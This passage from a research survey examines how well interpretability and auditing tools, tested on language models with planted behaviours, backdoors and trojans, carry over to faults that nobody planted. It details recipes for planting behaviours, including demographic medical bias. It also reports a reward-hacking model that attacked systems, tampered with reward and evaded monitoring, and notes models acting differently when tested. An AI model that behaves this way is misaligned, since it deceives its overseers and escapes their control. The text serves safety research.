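The differences reveal the subject of the training data much more reliably than the details of the behavior. That is a problem for a benchmark, because a tool can score well by detecting traces of baking while the model processes a random web page. We wouldn't expect to find such traces in a model that learned a few false claims about cakes in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found minimal or no traces after broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat model. The traces of narrow training were so strong that the agent did about as well when the researchers used the raw model, from before chat training, as the baseline for comparison.

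They attribute the traces to overfitting. Every document in a set about cakes is about cakes, so the model can predict the documents slightly better if it represents baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the same part of the original model's:

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

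All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant representation of baking interferes there. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions.

If overfitting to one subject causes the traces, adding other subjects should reduce them. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even the smallest addition reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than grade 2. But the added texts also weakened the false beliefs planted in the models, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the reduction may have come from planting a weaker behavior. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while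 making sure the behavior survives.

### One behavior, seven recipes

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the strength of the behavior constant. They planted three harmless behaviors in two small models, OLMo 2 1B (whose entire training process is public) and Gemma 3 1B. One group of models treats eight false facts about baking as true, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F. Another favors Italian dishes whenever the conversation is about food, and the third brings up submarines in any military context.

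They used three basic recipes, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data:

- supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the behavior
- supervised fine-tuning on synthetic documents that convey it indirectly
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected

For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO minimizes

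$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the submarine pairs, the two responses differ mainly in whether they mention submarines.

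The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, plants the behavior while the chat model is still being made. OLMo's developers published the 378,301 preference pairs they used at one stage, so Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage with less than 2.5 percent of the pairs changed or added. They think this is closer to how a model might acquire a behavior during normal training.

To match the strength of the behavior across models, the researchers measured how often each model showed it on 435 prompts in the right context, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data. On test prompts, nearly all the models were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model in their group. The OLMo models brought up submarines in 75 to 81 percent of military answers, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary OLMo model. The rates were 23 to 31 percent for the false baking facts and 9 to 15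 percent for Italian food, versus about 3 percent for the ordinary model on both. The models hardly ever showed their behaviors on unrelated prompts.

Kane and colleagues require the behavior to appear in more than half of responses, a criterion only the submarine models would meet. A tool may fail on the Italian food models just because the behavior is weak. But that can't explain why the same tool does well on one of these models and badly on another.

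The submarine models built on OLMo show how much the training recipe can change what tools find. Szablewski and colleagues ran each model and the original on ordinary chats and applied the logit lens to the difference in their activations. A language model marked which of the 100 most probable tokens were related to the behavior, and the score is the total probability of the marked tokens. Layer 15 is the last layer.

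| Recipe | Training examples | Mentions submarines | Score at layer 14 | Score at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,040 | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 3,040 | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| DPO | 368 | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| DPO, mixed | 640 | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Integrated DPO | 385,283 | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

At the last layer, the model trained on demonstrations scores 20 times as high as the integrated model, which mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the model trained on demonstrations has the lowest score of the five. The table leaves out the two models trained on documents because an investigator could guess their behavior from ordinary outputs, so a white-box tool would have added little.

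Results from activation oracles varied at least as much. The oracle received activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the behavior and answered generic questions about those differences. A language model that didn't know the behavior then tried to name it from the oracle's answers. It succeeded 41.1 percent of the time on average for the models made by the seven recipes, but 10.8 percent for the integrated DPO models. Across the whole collection, accuracy on individual models ranged from 0 to more than 90 percent.

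The researchers also made 96 more models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from another model's responses. Each student learned from a teacher built on the other base model, and showed the behavior about as often as its teacher. Oracle accuracy on the students averaged 16.3 percent. It was 28.9 percent when the teacher had been trained on demonstrations, 21.7 percent on documents, and 5.6 percent with DPO. Scoring the oracle's answers against the wrong behavior gave false-positive rates of up to 6.4 percent, so the oracle detected almost nothing in the students of DPO teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students don't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data because they see the behavior only in their teachers' ordinary writing. They didn't test this explanation.

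Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between recipes. When the researchers retrained the baking models on OLMo with the data in two other orders, the scores barely changed. However, the tools did poorly on most of the baking models, so their scores had little room to vary.

Other choices did matter. When the researchers replaced the adapted conversations for the submarine models with entirely synthetic ones, the new models were generally harder to read with the logit lens and steering. The ranking of recipes sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma, and it also depended on whether the tool could compare the finished model with the original. On the Italian food models, oracles given only the finished model did about equally well on every recipe, while oracles given its difference from the original did far better on some recipes than on others.

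Sparse autoencoders were the least useful tool in the study. The researchers tested a public autoencoder on twelve of the Gemma models using unrelated prompts, and only one scored above the noise. All five submarine models scored above the noise on prompts about military subjects, but an auditor would have to suspect military subjects before choosing those prompts.

### Checking more than the target behavior

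A recipe can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues give the example of two of the baking models that show the behavior equally often, one of which repeats itself when asked an ordinary question. They argue in *How to train your model organism* that a test of interpretability tools should use models that are still as capable and natural as the ones people want to understand. They propose three kinds of check:

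- **Behavior:** the model shows the target behavior when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **Capability:** the model does about as well as the original on MMLU, on a test of chat quality called MT-Bench, and on exams in its own field if it has one.
- **Naturalness:** its written reasoning looks like the original's, and the activation differences that Minder and colleagues studied don't give away the subject of its training.

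For reasoning, a language model sees examples from both models and then judges which of them wrote a new solution to a math problem. If it is right a share $d$ of the time, the score is

$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big).$$

A judge that can only guess has $d=0.5$, which gives a score of 1. A judge that is right 77 percent of the time gives a score of 0.46.

That is about the average Wang and colleagues found for 80 models from Pando, a published collection in which each model follows a hidden rule for recommending whether to buy a car. The models had originally been trained with supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers. After Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules with DPO, their reasoning looked much more natural and they regained most of the chat quality they had lost.

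They then built their own models, which show demographic bias when answering medical questions. One bias makes the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another makes it recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third makes it choose low doses for Asian patients. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with many combinations of settings and kept the 163 of 603 candidates that showed the bias often enough in the targeted patients without showing it too often in others.

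Among these, the DPO models stayed closer to the original. For the age bias, their accuracy on general medical questions was 88 percent of the original's on average, compared with 74 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The advice to prefer DPO has a condition, though. Plain DPO usually failed to plant the biases, because it rewards only the gap between the two responses and can leave both improbable. For the race bias, 70 percent of the responses contained no readable answer. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning does:

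$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\ln\pi(y^+),\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

They also recommend merging, which averages the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_0+q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

The value of $q$ ranges from 0 for the original model to 1 for the model with all of its new training. For one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers held steady down to $q=0.8$ and became too low at $q=0.6$. As $q$ fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original's. Merged models had the best combined score for every bias, but for race and gender the advantage over DPO alone was within the margin of error. Only 58 of the 315 merged candidates kept a strong enough bias without spreading it to other patients, compared with 34 of 72 for unmerged DPO.

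### Whether these checks predict auditing results

Wang and colleagues claim that their checks predict how well tools recover a planted behavior. They tested this with an auditing agent that saw ten answers from each medical model and could question the model. In some runs, the agent could also use a white-box tool.

The evidence that the checks predict the agent's success is weak. Of 60 correlations between the checks and the agent's scores, only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The checks predicted the content of the tools' raw output somewhat better, but the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. For example, the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform the activations, returned more bias-related tokens for models with better chat quality when the bias was about race (a correlation of 0.29), but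 fewer when it was about gender (−0.40) or age (−0.49). A benchmark builder who knows that a recipe has damaged the model's chat quality therefore can't tell whether this made the audit easier or harder.

The type of bias mattered more. When a model gave a biased answer, its written reasoning openly used the patient's race 79 percent of the time, gender 44 percent and age 9 percent. Without white-box tools, the agent also succeeded most often on race, then gender, then age.

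Wang and colleagues also reran two of the tools on 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens worked better on more capable models when it read the finished model alone (its correlation with MMLU was 0.76). This seems to conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' finding that their most realistic recipe usually made models harder to read, but the two results rest on different tools. The activation oracles, which gave Szablewski and colleagues their clearest result, showed no significant correlation with any of the checks. The logit lens readings behind the 0.76 are also so small that a higher one would hardly help an auditor. In Szablewski and colleagues' measurements, tokens related to the behavior never got more than 0.08 percent of the probability when the lens read the finished model alone, compared with up to 68.7 percent when it read the difference from the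 original.

A control in the Pando experiment shows that such correlations can mislead. Among the original 80 models, those with better exam and chat scores were easier to audit with nearly every tool. They were also easier for an agent that saw only ten of the model's yes-or-no answers. Those answers were all consistent with the rule, so the model's general ability can't have affected them. The difficulty of the hidden rule explains both results. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage to the model's general ability. The correlations disappeared once the researchers controlled for difficulty. The comparison before and after retraining avoids the problem because each rule stays the same. In that comparison, only the logit lens had a robust link to the checks.

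Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that the checks are only proxies for realism. A developer who optimizes for the checks could produce a model that passes them all but is still unrealistic in ways they don't measure.

### Whether to mix in unrelated data

The advice on mixing is contradictory. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible, while Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason for it. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect from mixing. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two, and left it about the same in four.

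Wang and colleagues' checks of the same models allow a more direct test. They measured the traces almost as Minder and colleagues did, as the share of Patchscope tokens that relate to the training. They measured chat quality on a scale from 1 to 10, where the ordinary OLMo model scores 5.34.

| Behavior and recipe | Traces, unmixed | Traces, mixed | Chat quality, unmixed | Chat quality, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
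| Baking, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% | 5.24 | 5.15 |
| Baking, demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.14 | 3.85 |
| Baking, DPO | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.30 | 5.01 |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% | 4.84 | 3.67 |
| Italian food, demonstrations | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.56 | 3.79 |
| Italian food, DPO | 5.5% | 0.0% | 5.19 | 4.60 |
| Submarines, demonstrations | 3.1% | 0.2% | 4.57 | 4.15 |
| Submarines, DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.24 | 5.41 |

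Four of the unmixed models had traces above 1 percent, and mixing nearly eliminated them in three. The exception is the baking model trained on documents, which had by far the strongest traces and is the one most like the models in Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment. So the two papers do partly disagree. One possible reason is that Minder and colleagues let the planted beliefs weaken as they added web text, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behavior equally strong. Another is the amount of data, since the unmixed baking model was trained on 960 documents and Minder and colleagues' models on 40,000. Repeating Minder and colleagues' experiment with the strength of the beliefs held constant would show which explanation is right.

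The rest of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Wang and colleagues' medical models already had almost no traces, so mixing could only do harm. It most consistently harmed the style of the reasoning, which became less natural in all six comparisons. One chat dataset was full of formatted lists, and after training on it, the models used bullet points in 11 percent of their math solutions, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. The DPO models' chat quality and medical accuracy did not suffer. An auditor who noticed the bullet points would know that somebody had retrained the model, but not that it was biased.

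The table may also make mixing look worse than it is. Szablewski and colleagues found afterwards that about 36 percent of the chat dataset they mixed into the demonstration and DPO models was duplicates, which could have lowered chat quality. Mixing in web text instead can also lower chat quality, at least in supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers. The Pando models with web text mixed in lost about 37 percent of the original model's chat quality, compared with 10 to 20 percent for those without.

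### Planting each behavior several ways

No single recipe is therefore safe to use alone. A benchmark should plant each behavior by several recipes, and its builder should treat the recipe as a source of uncertainty in its own right. If the recipes were random draws from all the ways one could plant a behavior, the standard error of a tool's average score would be

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Rn}},$$

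where $R$ is the number of recipes, $n$ is the number of runs on each model, $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation between recipes and $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose that $\sigma_R$ is 25 percentage points and $\sigma_E$ is 45. With one recipe and 240 runs, the standard error is 25 points, and further runs would hardly reduce it. With six recipes and 40 runs each, it is 11 points for the same number of runs.

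Researchers choose the recipes they know rather than drawing them at random, so the selection should include recipes that differ as much as possible. Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding students of DPO-trained teachers, which are easy to make and hard to interpret, and integrated training where the original data is public. They also ask builders to match the strength of the behavior across recipes and to report it. The set should include both mixed and unmixed versions, because neither is reliably the harder test.

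The results should show each tool's score for every recipe next to its average. Suppose one tool identifies the behavior in 90 percent of runs on models trained on demonstrations and 10 percent on DPO models, while another manages 45 percent on both. The first tool has the higher average, 50 percent against 45. It would score twice as high as the second on a benchmark that used only models trained on demonstrations, but less than a quarter as high on one that used only DPO models.

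Developers should also hold out at least one training recipe when they tune a tool. Otherwise, the tool could fail on a new recipe, as the linear weight classifier failed on new triggers in TrojAI's round 13.

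## Whether success on planted behavior predicts success on behavior nobody planted

A tool that works on a held-out recipe can find behavior that somebody planted in an unfamiliar way. AI companies also rely on results from models with planted behavior when they assess models that might have hidden goals nobody planted. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) uses trials on model organisms to help address whether deception could distort the evidence that a model lacks consistent dangerous goals. According to *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), one general claim in the company's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 is that an assessment using simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring and outside testing found no evidence of dangerous goals.

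Finding no evidence means little unless the tools would probably have found a goal if there had been one. Suppose that a share $b$ of models have a hidden goal, and that the tools find a share $h$ of these goals and never raise a false alarm. After the tools find nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden goal anyway is

$$\frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h)+(1-b)}.$$

Suppose the probability $b$ that a model has a hidden goal is 5 percent before an audit, and the audit finds nothing. If the tools detect a fraction $h$ of 80 percent of hidden goals, the probability falls to 1 percent. If they detect only 20 percent, it falls to 4 percent, so the audit gives the company little evidence that the model is safe from hidden goals. A benchmark measures $h$ for planted behavior, but the company needs to know $h$ for goals nobody planted.

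### Inferences from a benchmark score

A tool that finds planted trojans may still miss faults nobody planted. The usual argument is that training fixes a planted trojan unusually firmly in a network, which may make it easier to find than weaker faults. Casper and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark, but their results don't fit it well, since people using the best tools found the natural feature trojans far more easily than the much stronger style trojans. The benchmark's twelve trojans are too few to separate the effect of a trigger's strength from that of its type.

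Casper and colleagues also have some direct evidence for the inference. They used SNAFUE, one of their four best tools, to look for copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one ordinary picture into another makes a classifier give the wrong label. SNAFUE reproduced attacks that earlier researchers had found by hand and that nobody had planted. However, Casper and colleagues knew in advance which attacks they hoped to reproduce, which made the task easier than finding an unknown fault.

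Researchers also reason that a tool that can't find a planted trojan has no chance with a subtler fault. This holds only if the planted case is easier for that particular tool, and sometimes it isn't. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no feature for a planted trigger that almost never occurs there, but it is more likely to have features for the common words and subjects behind a natural shortcut. People may also find natural faults easier to guess. A blurry image of cutlery is enough to suggest that a network associates forks with food, but nobody would guess a planted association between forks and cicadas. Casper and colleagues therefore doubt that failure on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool.

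If an attribution method fails on a planted trojan, it is much safer to infer that it will fail on natural faults than it is to infer success on them from success on the trojan, because it is hard to think of a natural fault that would be easier to highlight than a colored square pasted into a photograph.

Someone choosing between tools may not care about hit rates, as long as the best tool on planted behavior is also the best on natural faults. Suppose that we test five tools (all invented) on both:

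| Tool | Planted behaviors found | Rank | Natural faults found | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 30% | 2 |
| B | 60% | 2 | 35% | 1 |
| C | 50% | 3 | 20% | 3 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 10% | 5 |
| E | 30% | 5 | 15% | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of tool $i$, and there are $n$ tools,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

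The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 0.8. This is a high correlation, but with only five tools it isn't significant at the 5 percent level. Five tools can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of these agree with the first ranking at least this well, so a random order would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more 6.7 percent of the time. Counting equally strong disagreement as well raises this to 13 percent. Most comparisons of interpretability tools include only a handful, too few to confirm that a ranking carries over.

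There is some reason to expect that success on planted behavior doesn't predict success on behavior nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even among planted behaviors, which tools help an agent depends on how the behavior was planted. Scores also depend on the model being tested. Wang and colleagues found that their agent's success without white-box tools correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned its bias.

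### Whether a trojan differs from an ordinary feature

These inferences would be easier to judge if we knew how a planted trojan differs from something a network learned by itself. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that the two can't be distinguished without assumptions about the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures leaned toward "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. The altered images look fairly realistic and their labels are correct, so a defender who flagged the hats would have no principled reason not to flag any other object that often appears with cats.

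An attacker may not need to alter a model or its training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier research found that antlers push classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 toward "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the tennis ball would count as a trojan under most definitions.

They conclude that every defense depends on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it. Some defenses assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's activations, others that the trigger is small, others that the poisoned examples don't help the network on clean data, and others that the clean data contains enough common, reliable features. An attacker who violates the assumption gets past the defense. For example, the hat is too large a trigger for a defense that assumes small ones.

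Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, they take a feature $\phi$, such as "contains a red square", and let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The output they use is the margin by which the network favors the example's training label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

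$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

Adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a network's accuracy on that breed, while adding another picture with sky in it changes little. If the trigger isn't the strongest feature, another feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first.

They tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, with 1.5 to 10 percent of the training data poisoned. For each setting, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of the data to estimate how much each training example affects the output on every other one. In seven settings, the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean examples with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. In the remaining setting it was 0.61, because there were so many poisoned examples that the network had already learned the trojan completely and one more made no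 difference. Training on 30 percent of the data at a time instead of 50 percent raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99.

This supports a limited inference from success on planted trojans to success on natural ones. If a trojan is simply a strong feature, a tool that finds strong features should also find natural trojans of similar strength, but we can't expect it to find weaker ones. Casper and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that trojans are strong associations, but its poisoning rates are 45 to 300 times as high as the rate they used for patches, and some of their own trojans were weak. A benchmark builder should therefore measure the strength of each trojan rather than assume they are all strong.

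### Natural trojans in networks nobody tampered with

TrojAI's evaluators had a practical reason to look for natural trojans, since finding one in a clean model would count as a false alarm for the detector. They prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the fault.

The evaluators began by taking each research team's best detector and picking out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had flagged as trojaned. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. The evaluators then compared them with random groups of clean models to see what the flagged models had in common. In some rounds, the flagged models had undergone unusually strong adversarial training, which is meant to make a network robust to small hostile changes in its input. In round 5, half of them came from just one of the round's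 eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews.

This doesn't show that the models contain natural trojans. Detectors built on the same training models may share weaknesses, and a dataset that differs from the rest could cause errors in all of them. The evaluators say that finding the cause would take further work.

For the traffic-sign classifiers in round 11, they searched for triggers directly by optimizing a patch until it made a model misclassify many images in the same way. They ran each search five times from different starting points. The smallest patches on the sign itself covered 5 to 15 percent of it, like the polygons the program had used as triggers.

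The search found patches that worked on clean models, though less reliably than planted triggers, which worked nearly every time. It also rediscovered planted triggers. Of the small patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time on trojaned models and were applied to a category with a planted trigger, 73 percent led to the label the attacker had chosen. After the evaluators removed patches that overlapped with a planted trojan, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable. Patches of random noise or plain black did much worse than optimized ones, so covering part of the sign wasn't enough.

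Here the same search ran on planted and unplanted faults, and the planted ones were stronger, as predicted by the objection that success on planted faults may not carry over to unplanted ones. But nobody knows which faults the clean models contain. A patch that fools one of them could reflect something the network learned from its data, such as a color that is common on one kind of sign, or it could be an adversarial pattern that means nothing to people. We can therefore measure how well the patches work, but not how many natural trojans the search missed.

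A third method starts from a list of suspected causes instead of a search. The evaluators trained a classifier on the Functional Map of the World, a public dataset of over a million satellite images, to recognize about 60 kinds of place. They then looked for circumstances that changed its error rate within one category. If the classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ images wrong in one circumstance and a share $p'$ of $n'$ images wrong otherwise, and $p^*$ is its overall error rate on both groups, the score is

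$$z=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning and −15.5 for one band of longitude. The evaluators tried many time windows and reported the most extreme one, but that selection alone could not produce a score nearly this far from zero by luck.

However, $z$ measures how certain we can be of a difference, not how large it is. Error rates of 33 and 30 percent on 10,000 images each give a score of 4.6, but an attacker who switched from one circumstance to the other would raise the error rate by only three percentage points. The method also assumes that the circumstances are independent of each other and of the category, which is doubtful for time of day and longitude. The evaluators planned to test whether detectors respond to natural trojans by checking whether they raise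 more false alarms on models with high scores, but left this for future work.

The evidence on language models is much thinner. TrojAI's work on natural trojans in language models used only poisoned models and a clean one for comparison. In a poisoned Llama 2, the researchers compared one prompt, "Can you help me rob a bank?", with and without the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", and found that the model's attention to the trigger was high. In two versions of Gemma 2 poisoned with the words "thick" and "seriously", five prompts per word gave a similar result. The researchers hoped this would encourage similar work on natural trojans, but they didn't study any.

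### Predicting how unmodified models behave

Language models have faults that resemble natural trojans, and people can find their causes by editing prompts. The parameter-renaming experiment by Karvonen and colleagues was part of a larger test of interpretability tools on such faults. In another of their examples, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did this on other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so "MATLAB" acts like a trigger that nobody planted.

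The researchers built a pipeline called CHIVE that collects such cases automatically:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviors that appear in at least 30 percent of the responses.
3. The same model, working as an investigator, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behavior. After each edit, the target answers 30 more times, and another model counts how often the behavior appears.
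4. Judges check how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The researchers use the results of the edits as ground truth rather than the explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior appears by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying. After the researchers removed claims with vague causes, muddled edits or results they couldn't reproduce, 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B remained. Before the last two filters, half the claims were true and half were false.

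Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the conversation and the claim, and in the others it could also call a tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free-form text. None of them could change the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

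None of the tools improved the predictions. With the standard settings, ROC-AUC was 0.005 lower with the oracle, 0.005 lower with the sparse autoencoder, and 0.012 lower with the natural-language autoencoder, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and with more tool calls. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, with no gain.

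The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorized, and sometimes misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the behavior and the feature that the edit changed, but not that the feature caused the behavior. A judge found an explicit statement of cause in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

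Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better in auditing games because the traces of narrow fine-tuning have nothing to do with the conversation, so they stand out. A natural behavior usually has its cause in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. For example, when the model draws a sine wave, a tool that reports "MATLAB" and "sine wave" adds nothing to what the auditor can already see in the conversation.

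This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behavior may not carry over, but the two tests differ in more than whether the behavior was planted. In an auditing game, the agent has to work out what the behavior is. Here the predictor already knows the behavior and has to judge one proposed cause. It was also much stronger than the Claude Haiku 4.5 agent in AuditBench, and with only the conversation it may have inferred most of what anyone could. Karvonen and colleagues don't know the highest achievable score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. Autoencoders also did little for the AuditBench agent, which weakens the contrast with auditing games.

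A tool could therefore fail this test and still be good at suggesting ideas. The researchers doubt that such suggestions help much when an auditor already knows the behavior. They checked this on four unplanted behaviors that the builders of the natural-language autoencoder had used it to explain. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Given only a description of each behavior, two older Claude models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Four published cases are a small and selective sample, though, and they provide little evidence about cases where nobody has noticed the behavior yet.

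Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is a proxy, because anyone who can run the model could simply make the edit. They argue that failure on it is a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognized a test. This inference from failure needs the same condition as the earlier one. Hidden awareness of a test might appear in the activations as a concept that is absent from the conversation, which these tools are good at finding.

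### Hidden goals that arose in training

The faults that companies fear most are unwanted goals, and researchers have now seen models develop goals that nobody specified. The best-studied cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using non-production environments, and released their models for others to examine.

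In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew a model could cheat in. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. The researchers conclude that it appears to seek reward within the current task.

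The visible grader works much like a trigger, and an auditor who never included one would have found a well-behaved model. The ground truth is weaker than for a trojan because the researchers chose the environments but not the goal, which they had to infer from behavior. "Seeks reward" and "does whatever the visible check accepts" predict the same actions in many tests. Distinguishing them requires a test where their predictions differ, such as one where the model could change its reward without satisfying the check.

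The cause is easier to establish than the goal. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The study also trained a control model in the same environment with these loopholes closed. If only the first model becomes misaligned, the loopholes are responsible, because the rest of the training was the same. The study also tried to prevent the misalignment with about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but this didn't work.

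Behavioral evidence can also be incomplete. Anthropic warns that its auditors search for interesting failures, often in scenarios tailored to the model they are auditing. Two models may therefore appear to differ only because the auditors didn't find the scenario that would have exposed the failure in the second one. A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test. So an answer key built from transcripts can omit a goal the model has, and a tool that found that goal would appear to have raised a false alarm.

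Deliberate concealment is an even harder case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant trojans that no efficient method can detect in some kinds of classifier, even with access to the weights and training data. No benchmark score can therefore guarantee how a tool will perform in the worst case.

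### A paired study

None of these studies measures how well a tool's score on planted behavior predicts its score on natural faults. A study could do so by giving every natural fault a planted twin:

1. Collect natural faults whose causes experiments have established, without using any of the tools to be tested. CHIVE's prompt edits could supply some, and models trained with and without loopholes could supply others.
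2. Measure how often each fault appears with its trigger and without it.
3. Plant a similar fault in a copy of the same model and adjust the training until it appears equally often. For the MATLAB fault, the twin might replace the user's data with a straight line in conversions to Julia, provided that the original model doesn't already do this.
4. Give the same tools, budget and questions to investigators who don't know which faults somebody planted, and include models with no known fault as controls.

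The planted twins should come from several training recipes, so that a difference between planted and natural faults isn't just the effect of one recipe. Some should also be stronger than their natural counterparts, to show how much of any difference comes from strength.

Suppose that one tool produces these results on 50 pairs:

| | Found the natural fault | Missed the natural fault |
|---|---|---|
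| Found the planted twin | 15 | 15 |
| Missed the planted twin | 3 | 17 |

The tool found 60 percent of the planted faults and 36 percent of the natural ones. In 18 pairs it found only one of the two faults, and in 15 of those it found the planted one. A split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time if both kinds were equally hard to find, so the benchmark would overstate the tool's hit rate on natural faults. But the planted results would still help predict the natural ones, because the tool found the natural fault in 50 percent of the pairs where it found the planted one and in 15 percent of the pairs where it missed the planted one.

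Testing the ranking takes many tools. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.8 at the 5 percent level, the study would need about ten. For a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 29, which is more than any of the benchmarks described so far has tested. Noise makes this harder, because it lowers the correlation that the researchers observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2},$$

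where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of the variation in each set of scores that reflect real differences between tools. If both are 0.7, even a perfect correlation would look like 0.7. Running each tool more often on more faults would reduce the noise, and would be easier than inventing another twenty tools.

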